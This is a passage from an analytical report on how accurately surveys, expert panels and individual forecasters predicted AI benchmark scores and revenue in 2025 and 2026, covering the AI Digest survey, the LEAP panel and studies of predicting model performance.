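About three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and reported that it had scored about 24% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which the previous best was 2%. People who answered the survey after the announcement had much better information than those who answered before it.

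### How close the median came

The table shows the best score available to respondents as a baseline, the median forecast and the outcome. The last column gives the median forecast's error in log-odds, which is negative where the forecast was too low.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | – |
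| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | +0.55 |
| Cybench (computer-security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | −1.03 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −0.57 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | −0.03 |

RE-Bench has no log-odds error because its scores aren't percentages. A score of 0 matches the code that the AI system is given to improve, and 1 matches an expert's solution, so a system can score above 1. Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld outcome as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. Epoch AI originally described the median forecast as fairly close, but it was about 13 points below the corrected figure.

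The respondents' forecasts were too high on SWE-bench, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and almost exactly right on the other two benchmarks. In 2022, nearly all forecasters had been too low on every benchmark. The shorter forecasting horizon must have helped this time, as must the respondents' general expectation of fast progress.

The survey's median FrontierMath forecast of 40% is less impressive than it looks, because it combined forecasts made before o3, which expected about 11%, with later ones that expected about 51%. According to Epoch AI, the median of the early forecasts was about 30 points too low and the median of the later ones about 10 points too high. A different mix of early and late respondents would have produced a different overall median. The later group may also have started from too high a figure, since o3's 24% score came from OpenAI's own testing. Epoch AI, which runs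 the benchmark and whose results settled the question, measured a highest score of about 19% for o3.

To understand why forecasts for Cybench missed by 20 points, Epoch AI looked at the explanations that a few dozen respondents had written. Some had said that the tasks were hard but had not extrapolated the existing trend. Others had expected AI companies to withhold high scores, which the companies in fact published, because a model that wins security contests might also be good at attacking computers and would attract scrutiny.

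The organisers also contributed to this miss. They had told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected the best Cybench score to rise by 1.11 in log-odds. The same rise from 45% gives a forecast of 71%, which would have missed by 11 points instead of 20.

A similar problem may explain the overshoot on SWE-bench. Respondents had argued that software tasks suit reasoning models, that companies train specifically for this test, and that scores climb quickly once a benchmark is in the steep part of its curve. Some of them started from o3's 71.7%. Binksmith and colleagues did not count that score because o3 had been allowed five attempts at each problem. The best eligible score at the end of December was 62%. Going from 71.7% to the forecast of 88% is a rise of 1.06 in log-odds.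 The same rise from 62% gives 82.5%, close to the actual 80.9%. Not everyone started from o3's score, so this can't be the whole explanation, and Epoch AI found the result slightly puzzling. It estimated that 5 to 10% of the problems are faulty, which would still allow scores of 90% or more.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome, and about four in ten of those who answered a benchmark question did so. The ranges contained the outcome 87% of the time on both RE-Bench and SWE-bench, 86% on OSWorld (probably calculated before the correction), 77% on FrontierMath and 70% on Cybench. The average was 81%, very close to the intended 80%, compared with only 58% for company revenue. The benchmark ranges did better than the narrow forecasts of 2022, but this result rests on only five outcomes, regardless of how many people gave ranges for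 each.

A much smaller crowd did almost as well. The same questions were open on Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, where between 8 and 15 people, all of whom had seen o3, had answered each benchmark question by February 2025. They expected higher scores than the AI Digest survey's median on all five benchmarks. That made them more accurate on Cybench (70.3%) and OSWorld (70.8%), but their FrontierMath forecast of 65.7% was 25 points too high. Over the four benchmarks with percentage scores, their forecasts missed by an average of 0.61 in log-odds, compared with 0.54 for the AI Digest survey, which had several hundred answers per question.

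### The ranking of individuals

AI Digest published a leaderboard of 413 respondents. Lifland chose the scoring method and ruled on the outcomes, and therefore stayed anonymous on the leaderboard. Scores ran from about −6 to 2, and higher was better. Epoch AI's averages for large groups of respondents are close to zero, so the method probably scores each person relative to the other respondents.

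The worst forecasters scored about three times as far below zero as the best scored above it. A leaderboard like this is better for identifying poor forecasters than for ranking those near the top. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, members of the public did much worse than the two selected groups, which performed nearly equally.

Several people with established reputations did well. Ajeya Cotra, who has studied AI timelines for years, came 3rd, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly places near the top of forecasting contests, came 14th. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, its staff who had agreed to be named were Jonas Vollmer (10th), Thomas Larsen (16th) and Daniel Kokotajlo (41st). If ranks were pure luck, the chance of all three finishing in the top tenth would be about one in a thousand.

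That calculation treats the three as independent, but they are colleagues who discuss AI every day. All three gained most on the same two questions, where they expected more progress on Cybench and less growth in public concern than the median respondent did. The public concern question is not about benchmarks. Kokotajlo and Larsen also both did worst on RE-Bench, where their forecasts were too high. These results are good evidence that the group's view of AI matched what happened in 2025, but weaker evidence about each member's skill.

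When people answered also mattered. Kokotajlo was 41st overall but 8th among the 138 people who answered before o3 was announced, so 33 of the top 41 answered after the announcement. About 12% of the later respondents finished in the top 41, compared with 6% of the earlier ones. Having the latest news doubled a person's chances of ranking that high, which is a large effect for something that isn't skill. Cotra's rank is more impressive than the number alone suggests, because she answered on 13 December, a week before the announcement, and was one of only two early respondents in the top 16.

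On the benchmark questions, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The first group's mean score was −0.014 and the second group's was +0.059, a difference that Epoch AI reports is not statistically significant (p = 0.39). If the groups were about the same size, the p-value implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of roughly 0.8, so a random member of the second group would outscore a random member of the first about 52% of the time.

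Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 generally predicted higher benchmark scores than the other group, which should have helped them on Cybench and OSWorld and hurt them on SWE-bench. The two groups tied because progress in 2025 was close to what the typical forecaster expected. If progress had been faster, the first group would probably have done better. The tie doesn't show which group is right about human-level AI because, as Epoch AI points out, people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about how much those scores mean.

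### Cotra's review of her own answers

Cotra reviewed her forecasts in a post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her forecasts were too high on almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where o3 exceeded her forecast a week after she made it. Her forecasts of OpenAI's danger ratings were reasonably accurate, and she expected public concern to grow somewhat more than it did.

Her worst answer was on the combined annualised revenue (a month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. She predicted about $17 billion, and the outcome was about $30.5 billion. At first she blamed a misreading, because she had thought the question was about total revenue over the year, which did turn out to be close to $17 billion. She then realised that this could not explain the error, because she had multiplied the survey's starting figure by the growth she expected,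 so her forecast measured the same kind of revenue as that figure, whichever kind she had in mind.

The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was too low. It used a number for OpenAI from August 2024, and the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Applying Cotra's growth rate to $6.4 billion gives about $23 billion, which removes a little under half of her error. The rest came from underestimating growth. She expected revenue to rise less than fourfold in a year, and it rose nearly fivefold.

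Cotra finished 3rd of 413 even though she overestimated most of the benchmarks and underestimated revenue by almost half. Her revenue forecast was still slightly better than that of the median respondent, who had predicted $16 billion. But someone using her forecast to plan an investment would have cared about the $13 billion shortfall rather than her rank.

Cotra's review also shows that a single miss is hard to learn from. A forecaster who got FrontierMath wrong on 13 December and one who got it nearly right on 30 December may have had the same understanding of AI. Cotra could explain most of her errors afterwards, but the explanations (an unexpected model, an outdated figure, faster growth) don't reveal a single habit she could correct for the following year.

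### What ten questions can show

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of dangers during the year, which left ten questions to score. Only five of those were about benchmarks. The three remaining questions about danger ratings all resolved "yes", so anyone inclined to expect OpenAI to announce higher ratings did well on all three.

Suppose that the noise variance on one question was about seven times the variance in skill among respondents, as it was for the Good Judgment Project's forecasters. Five independent benchmark questions would then give a reliability of 5/(5 + 7) = 0.42. With a correlation of 0.5 between questions, the five would be equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones, and reliability would fall to 0.19. If skill and luck both follow bell curves, 43% of the people in the top tenth of the ranking would also be in the top tenth for skill in the first case and 29% in the second,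 compared with 10% if the ranking were pure luck. Recruiting the top forty would therefore produce a better group than recruiting at random, but more than half of them would not be among the forty most skilled respondents.

With so few questions, the ranking also depends on how the organisers settle each one. On OSWorld, a forecast of 60% would have been more than seven points closer than a forecast of 80% when the outcome stood at 66.3%, but about five points further away after the outcome was corrected to 72.6%. OSWorld's maintainers had also replaced or altered most of its tasks in July 2025. The RE-Bench outcome came from five of its seven tasks. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues said that the question about chemical, biological and nuclear dangers could not be settled, because OpenAI had changed its definitions, but it appears in the final results as a "yes". The median respondent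 had given that outcome 30%, which is a Brier score of 0.49, so people who had been more sceptical were heavily penalised on a question that was nearly excluded.

Respondents could also skip questions. About 380 people answered on RE-Bench and 345 on Cybench, so some people on the leaderboard skipped the benchmark that respondents as a whole forecast least accurately.

### The 2026 survey

The organisers ran the survey again in January 2026, closing it on the 25th. They asked about benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and "uplift", meaning how much AI helps the people who use it. The questions run to the end of the year, so there is no new leaderboard yet. However, some people who did well in 2025 have published forecasts that can be compared with events so far.

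Cotra published her forecasts on 14 January. On the benchmark questions she stayed close to existing trends. Epoch AI's index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, stood at 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. She predicted it would reach 169, which she thought would mean about 80% on FrontierMath. She also forecast a "time horizon" of 24 hours. METR, where she now works, defines this as the time a human expert needs for software tasks that an AI system completes half the time. The best system's time horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by December.

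Her FrontierMath forecast was too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives the top score as 94% by September. She had expected the score to rise by 1.8 in log-odds during 2026, from 40.7% at the end of 2025, but it had already risen by 3.1 with three months left in the year. Most members of a separate expert panel were even further off, predicting less than 32% for the end of 2026, although they answered some months before she did.

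Cotra had revised her time horizon forecast by March. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she reported that a model released in February had reached about 12 hours, and she guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by December. But METR's range for that model was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge it. METR needs longer tasks to settle either her original forecast or the new one.

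Her median forecast for the three companies' combined revenue by December was $110 billion, with a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July. That median will probably be too low again, though by a smaller proportion than in 2025.

She had also listed ten tasks that AI systems might manage by the end of 2026, giving five of them about an 80% chance and the other five about 20%. If those probabilities were right, about five of the ten should happen in the year, or three by mid-August at a steady pace. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she counted two as clearly done (finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the Mathematical Olympiad), a simple story game as probably done, and a publishable mathematics paper as done "in spirit". She concluded that AI systems were completing the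 tasks 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. But her count comes to four at most, and one extra task out of ten could easily be chance. She also judged the results herself, with the help of two AI models.

Cotra's benchmark forecasts were too high for 2025 and have been too low for 2026. Expecting each year to continue the trend would produce this reversal if progress fell short of the trend in 2025 and exceeded it in 2026, whereas a fixed lean towards optimism or pessimism would not. She may still finish near the top for 2026, because almost everyone else's forecasts were also too low.

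The evidence on the AI Futures Project's staff is less direct. Todd counts *AI 2027*, the scenario the group published in 2025, among the most accurate forecasts he reviewed, and cites an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. It slightly overestimated the overall pace of progress and underestimated revenue. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that point. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were similarly off, too high on most benchmarks and too low on revenue.

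When the 2026 results are in, the organisers could compare the two years' scores for everyone who entered both. But with a reliability of 0.19, the expected correlation would be only 0.19 even if forecasters' skill didn't change, and a correlation that large could arise by chance among a hundred returning forecasters.

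## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: forecasts of FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro

The AI Digest survey drew volunteers, most of whom already expected AI to advance quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, has since tried to recruit a group that better represents expert opinion, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Since June 2025 the panel has answered five or six new questions about AI roughly every month, and the institute plans to continue until late 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and the first three surveys.

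### Who is on the panel and how they forecast

By November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The institute sought experts whom a government would be likely to consult, such as heavily cited authors and staff who had worked on leading models. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public, most of whom had worked diligently on the institute's earlier studies.

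Only about 7% of the experts on the institute's lists completed a survey, and they were not a representative sample. About 28% of them had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, and 8% worked at a leading AI company, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the medians hardly changed. But weighting can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as how closely a person follows benchmark results.

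Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and superforecasters receive $1,000. Members of the public receive $8 per survey. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, the median expert 44 and the median member of the public 29. Everyone works alone and forecasts once, whereas participants in the 2022 tournament debated for months.

For a benchmark score, each person sees the past results and the resolution rules, then forecasts the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The institute scores each percentile separately. If the outcome y is above a forecast q for quantile τ, the penalty is τ(y − q). If it is below, the penalty is (1 − τ)(q − y). A 25th percentile forecast ten points below the outcome therefore receives a penalty of 2.5, and one ten points above it receives 7.5. Like the Brier score, the rule is proper. The institute pays prizes for accuracy on top of the fees,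 though Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for the top few can tempt people to exaggerate.

### FrontierMath

In the first survey, participants forecast the top score on FrontierMath at three dates. The best score Epoch AI had measured at the time of the survey was 19%. The brackets in the table show the range that contains the middle half of each group's median forecasts.

| Date | Experts | Public | Outcome |
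|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | 31% (27–38%) | 27% (22–35%) | 40.7% |
| 1 January 2028 | 55% (41–70%) | 38% (28–50%) | – |
| 1 January 2031 | 75% (60–90%) | 50% (35–70%) | – |

The superforecasters' answers were similar to the experts'. For the first date, at least three quarters of both the experts and the public gave a median that was too low. The typical expert's 75th percentile was still high enough to include the result, at 41.3%, compared with 35% for the typical member of the public. Under the panel's scoring rule, the experts' typical percentiles would receive a total penalty of 9.4, and the public's would receive 16.3.

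We can use the spread of the forecasts to roughly estimate how much of the error was shared. A group's mean squared error is the square of its average error, which is the shared part, plus the variance among its members. If forecasts within each group follow a bell curve, the shared part makes up about 62% of the experts' mean squared error and 67% of the public's. An expert at the 75th percentile of forecasts missed by 3 points and one at the 25th by 13, but one question isn't enough to tell whether the first understood FrontierMath better or simply expects more of AI in general.

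Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, reports a much worse miss, but he probably gives the wrong date for his forecast. He writes that he forecast 32% for the end of 2026, that this was more bullish than most, and that the top score reached 94% by September of that year. The panel's question had no date at the end of 2026. The median expert gave 31% for 1 January 2026 and 55% for two years later, so a forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 would have been lower than most. If his 32% was for 1 January 2026, he missed by 9 points rather than 62. In that case, the colleagues who gave lower figures were also forecasting the end of 2025, so their answers can't be compared with Cotra's 80%, which was for the end of 2026.

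The forecasts for later dates look worse. The top score passed the median expert's forecast for January 2028 more than a year early and also passed 90%, the score at which the institute considers the benchmark saturated. Only 23% of experts and 6% of the public had expected saturation by the end of 2030.

However, a major update to the benchmark on 12 June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) reports Epoch AI's finding that every model scored higher on the new version, while the ranking of models stayed much the same. The 40.7% score is from the old version and the 94% score is almost certainly from the new one, so part of the rise came from the repairs.

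That part could be large. The update corrected 123 of the 300 problems in the panel's question and removed another 5. If all of those errors had caused right answers to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 57% on the old version. Some of the errors were probably less harmful, so the highest possible score was probably above that.

Under the panel's rules, the institute should try to have models tested on the April 2025 version of the problems, and otherwise settle the question with at least three outside experts. On that version, the median forecast of 55% for January 2028 could be almost exactly right, while models might be unable to reach the 75% forecast for 2031. Nobody on the panel could have known this, so the choice of version would change the ranking of forecasters for reasons unrelated to their skill.

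### The panel and the AI Digest respondents

The AI Digest respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right. The panel's experts answered about six months later and forecast 31%. We can't conclude that the AI Digest respondents did better without checking that both groups were forecasting the same thing.

The AI Digest and panel questions were nearly the same. Their deadlines were a day apart, both before the update, and neither counted the much harder "Tier 4" problems, which Epoch AI added only after the AI Digest survey had closed. The rules differed on who reported the score. *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, a prediction market that copied the AI Digest question, lists AI Digest as the source, while the panel relies on Epoch AI's own measurements. This had little effect on the outcome, but it changed the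 starting point considerably. Many AI Digest respondents began from the 24% that OpenAI had reported for o3, and the panel began from 19%.

The AI Digest's 40% figure combines answers given before and after o3, so the next table separates the two groups of respondents, as Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* did.

| Group | Best score known | Median forecast | Error in log-odds |
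|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest, before o3 | 2% | 11% | −1.71 |
| AI Digest, after o3 | 24% | 51% | +0.42 |
| Metaculus, February 2025 | 24% | 65.7% | +1.03 |
| LEAP experts, mid-2025 | 19% | 31% | −0.42 |
| LEAP public, mid-2025 | 19% | 27% | −0.62 |

The later AI Digest respondents and the LEAP experts missed by the same amount in opposite directions.

The two groups also expected a similar pace of progress. The later AI Digest respondents forecast a rise of 1.19 in log-odds over almost a year, and the experts forecast 0.65 over roughly half a year. One group started from a figure that was too high, and the other from one that was soon out of date, since a Google model scored 29% in August 2025. The comparison therefore provides no good evidence that people who expect rapid AI progress forecast this benchmark better than a broader panel of experts. However, the experts had a shorter period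 to predict, so an equally large error is slightly less excusable for them.

Like the panel, traders in the copied market forecast low. At one point, they put a 57% chance on a score of 35% or less, and only 9% on the range of 40 to 45% that contained the outcome.

### LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon

In its fourth survey, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the top score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Forecasts for 2030 varied widely, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting 60% or more.

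Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, a score the median expert had expected AI to take five years to reach. Todd gives the top score at the end of 2025 as 53%. He had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, which was well above the average forecast of every group on the panel but less than half the 2025 top score.

These percentages come from only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out, so each problem was worth almost 7 points. The median expert predicted about two correct answers, GPT-5.2 got five, and 53% corresponds to eight. The same reader noted that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, but three different problems between them. A forecaster who looked at individual problems could have seen that a model able to solve all three would score 20%, above the median forecast for the whole of the next year. Steinhardt had reasoned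 the same way about MMLU in 2022.

The rules also favoured high forecasts, because the test's makers replace the problems regularly and the panel's question counts the highest score. Suppose a model can solve 20% of the hard problems. It has a 16% chance of getting at least five right on a single set of 15, and about a 51% chance of doing so at least once over four such sets. The question would then record a score of at least 33%. Experts who forecast the models' real ability instead of their highest score were bound to forecast too low. This kind of luck can't plausibly explain the whole gap between 14% and 53%, which is 1.9 in log-odds.

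The panel also forecast a stricter version of METR's time horizon, based on tasks that a system completes 80% of the time instead of half the time. According to Todd, most members expected it to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, and the best system got there in April. He predicted 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, and thought in October that this was on track. On LiveCodeBench Pro, his forecast was also higher than most but nearly as wrong. His advantage on the time horizon is more informative because that forecast could have been too high and apparently wasn't.

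### Todd's scoring

Todd's October 2026 review compares groups of forecasters. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, he says, readers would have done well to expect what the leaders predicted would happen in six months to happen in six to eighteen months.

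The panel's data support only part of this ranking. The public expected less progress than the experts on FrontierMath and on most other questions. But superforecasters' answers were statistically indistinguishable from experts' on 69% of the forecasts that Murphy and colleagues compared. Where the two groups differed, the superforecasters usually expected less progress. Overall, a random expert predicts faster progress than a random superforecaster about 55% of the time, and faster than a random member of the public about 58% of the time. Forecasts differed even less between experts from different fields. In comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, 7.8% of the differences were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance.

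In one case the superforecasters were the most bullish group. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, by Good Judgment, which certifies many superforecasters, discusses the panel's fifth survey. The superforecasters' median date in that survey for AI to overtake top human forecasters on ForecastBench was 2028. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably reached parity. Since they had not necessarily overtaken the top humans, the 2028 forecast may still prove close.

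The company leaders are harder to compare with the panel because they did not answer its questions. Murphy and colleagues quote several of them but warn that the statements aren't directly comparable with the panel's forecasts. In December 2024, Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would exceed any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke of AI that would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in August 2025 that human-level AI might take five to ten years. These predictions can't all be slightly too optimistic. They have no percentiles or resolution rules, and a reviewer has to choose which remarks to count. Todd's rule of thumb was also fitted after the event and allows a threefold range of dates.

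Todd counts three of his five formal forecasts as falling inside his ranges and two, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, as much too low. If those ranges ran from the 25th to the 75th percentile, as the panel's format requires, a well-calibrated forecaster would expect two or three of five outcomes to fall inside them. By that standard he did fine, although some of the five can't resolve until the end of 2026.

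He attributes his low forecasts to two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He had also read score gains on a linear scale, without fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Those two rises are similar in log-odds, at 0.71 and 0.81, while a rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.20.

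The first mistake was reasonable, because someone who thinks two trends are equally likely to continue should forecast a result between them, and will be wrong whichever one continues. Many people faced the same choice with the same information, which would help explain why so many panel members forecast too low.

Applying the second lesson would not have corrected the FrontierMath forecast for 2025. The top score had risen from 1% for a model of June 2024 to 19% in April 2025. Extending that rise in a straight line of percentage points gives 34% for the end of the year. Extending it in log-odds gives 77%, nearly twice the actual 40.7%. Going from 1% to 2% means solving only a handful more problems but is a large change in log-odds, so extrapolating in log-odds can easily exaggerate trends that start near zero. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better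 afterwards. His LiveCodeBench Pro forecast dates from the last weeks of that year, so little time passed between his worst miss and the improvement.

Nearly all the errors he reports are forecasts that were too pessimistic, so his list mostly favors optimists. His example about work shows how easily a low forecast can be misread. Most people expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. But the panel had been given a starting figure of 2%, and a later version of the underlying study implied about 4.1%. Forecasters who said 4% had therefore expected AI use to double, while it grew by about 40% from the revised starting figure. Their forecast was too low even though they overestimated growth.

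Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous open questions in mathematics, in about 2054. He reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to solve one by 2027. Todd's own forecast was 7%, which he calls "woefully off".

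Those low figures will probably score very well on the panel's question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so, at least two years after publication. A solution from September 2026 therefore couldn't count until late 2028. Mayland gave 2% for 2027 because of this rule, and 40% for 2030, twice the median. If the question resolves "no", Todd's 7% earns a Brier score of 0.005, while someone who expected a breakthrough and said 90% gets 0.81. Reading rules carefully is a forecasting skill that superforecasters practise, but it is different from knowing how fast AI will improve.

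### Finding the most accurate members

As questions resolve, the institute plans to look for especially accurate individuals in each group of panel members, compare the accuracy of the different kinds of experts, and test whether telling members how they did improves their later forecasts. It also wants to know what the most accurate members believe about other topics. It has commented on single results, such as LiveCodeBench Pro, but does not appear to have published accuracy scores for the panel yet.

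The panel is better suited to measuring differences in forecasting skill than the 2022 tournament was, because its members are expected to answer nearly every question. Five or six questions a month for three years would come to about 200. If the ratio of noise to skill were the same as in the Good Judgment Project, reliability would be about 0.58 with a correlation of 0.1 between questions, and 0.22 with a correlation of 0.5. Including questions about drug sales, electricity and employment should make the correlation lower than it would be with benchmark questions alone, but many of these questions don't resolve until 2030 or later.

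Murphy and colleagues tested whether people who are good at forecasting other things forecast AI differently. They scored the accuracy of 832 members of the public on 24 earlier questions about near-term events, such as share prices and temperatures, and compared the more accurate half with the less accurate half on 68 forecasts about AI. The two groups were indistinguishable on 50% of these forecasts, while the more accurate group expected less progress on 28% and more on 22%. Correlations between accuracy and the size of the forecasts ranged from −0.20 to 0.27. Choosing forecasters by their general record would therefore have done little to correct the public's low expectations. The more accurate group might still be better at forecasting AI if its answers were less scattered around the same median, which the institute can check as the questions resolve.

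Comparing the beliefs of the most accurate members risks being circular. Almost everyone's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were too low, so the best scores will go mainly to people who expected fast progress, and they will expect fast progress on other questions too. The institute could guard against this by giving equal weight to questions on which cautious forecasts were more accurate. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output so far. A member who forecast high benchmark scores and low job losses would have shown more than general optimism about AI.

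## Predicting a system's score without running the test: people, language models and statistics

Members of the expert panel forecast the results of systems that did not exist yet, so a mistaken view of the pace of AI progress affected most of their answers. This error does not arise when the system already exists and only its score on a particular test is unknown. People, language models and statistical methods have all been used to predict such scores. Their accuracy varies widely, and much of the variation seems to come from how much information each had about the system's other results.

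### Carlini's two experiments on his readers

In August 2023 the computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini published *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, a game on his website (Carlini, 2023). Visitors read a task and its correct answer, then gave the probability that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, would get it right. The 28 tasks included naming the capital of France, solving an integral, drawing the American flag and finding the best move in tic-tac-toe.

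The site reported log scores without the minus sign, so lower is better and always answering 50% gives 0.69. According to Carlini's published results pages, the average visitor did worse than 0.69 on 26 of the 28 tasks. The exceptions were the tasks on the capital of France and the integral. The average across all tasks was 1.40, about what someone would score by giving the actual outcome a 25% chance every time.

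These averages probably understate the typical visitor's skill. Giving 0.1% to an outcome that then happens is penalised as heavily as ten answers of 50%, so a few overconfident visitors can make the average much worse. Carlini also seems to have chosen tasks that people would misjudge, since he asked visitors to send him more that revealed "surprising capabilities or weaknesses".

Two visitors' results pages show how much people's scores could differ. Visitor A's loss averaged 1.23 per task, while the losses on Carlini's page for visitor B average 0.85. The site rated both as overconfident. A was 99.9% certain on 13 tasks but wrong on three of them, and those three mistakes make up 60% of A's total loss. If A had said 77% on all 13, the share A got right, A's average loss would have been 0.74, lower than B's. This correction uses hindsight, but it suggests that A did worse than B because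 of overconfidence, not because A knew less about GPT-4. Even the corrected score is slightly worse than the score from saying 50% on every task.

Carlini's next experiment tested overconfidence directly. *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) asked readers thirty questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For quantities, readers gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. Carlini (2025) reviewed the responses the following February, before he had settled any of the questions, and could already tell that many of the ranges would miss the answer. One question asked what share of the other participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. The ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible result could fall inside more than half of them, although readers could have entered 0 to 100%.

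Carlini saw the same overconfidence throughout the survey, and some of it came from out-of-date knowledge. A few people's ranges for the programming contest ended below 50%, a level he thought OpenAI's o1 had probably passed before they answered.

The AI Digest respondents, who answered at about the same time, gave well-calibrated ranges for benchmark scores. But they forecast only a year ahead from a stated starting score, and they could skip the ranges, so differences in the questions may explain the contrast as much as differences between the forecasters do.

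### How people generalise from what they have seen

Most users ask a system only a handful of questions before relying on it, and infer how it would answer others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of such inferences in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Paid participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems that were difficult for earlier language models.

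Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not lead people to revise. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would, and concentrated on those. Given one pair that led most people to revise and one that didn't, BERT could tell them apart 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a rule based only on whether the model's earlier answer was right. BERT predicted that people would revise more often after seeing a wrong answer (46%) than a right one (32%).

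People's reactions can be predictable only if people generalise in similar ways, in which case they will also make similar mistakes. For example, volunteers who saw Meta's Llama-2 work out an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do a sum, which it then got wrong. But Vafa and colleagues studied people only in aggregate and say that individuals may generalise differently, so their data don't show how much forecasting skill varies.

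Vafa and colleagues are best known for concluding that more capable models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences, because people trust them with too much. The evidence for that ranking is thin. They compared BERT's estimates of human expectations with the answers of eight models. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the best match, at 0.569. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, but the top model, the much weaker Alpaca, scored only 0.392. At that weighting, the score is close to the average chance people would give a model of failing the questions it gets wrong. People would have given both models a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, so they overtrusted both to about the same degree.

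*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people who use an AI system for several tasks in a row carry expectations over from the latest task to the next, as though they had formed a single impression of the system. Someone who finds a model reliable at writing fluent text may then trust it too much with facts or planning. The habit is partly sensible, because a model that beats its rivals at one task usually beats them at others too. But its lead over them doesn't show which task is harder, and the best available model may still write well and plan badly.

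### Language models that read a description of the test

In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) gave language models a written description of a test and asked them to predict the score, from 0 to 100, that GPT-4 or GPT-4o had achieved on it. The description covered the task, the source of the data, the scoring method and the prompt, but left out the test's name and all results. Forecasts like these could help researchers judge whether a planned test would be too easy or too hard before they build it.

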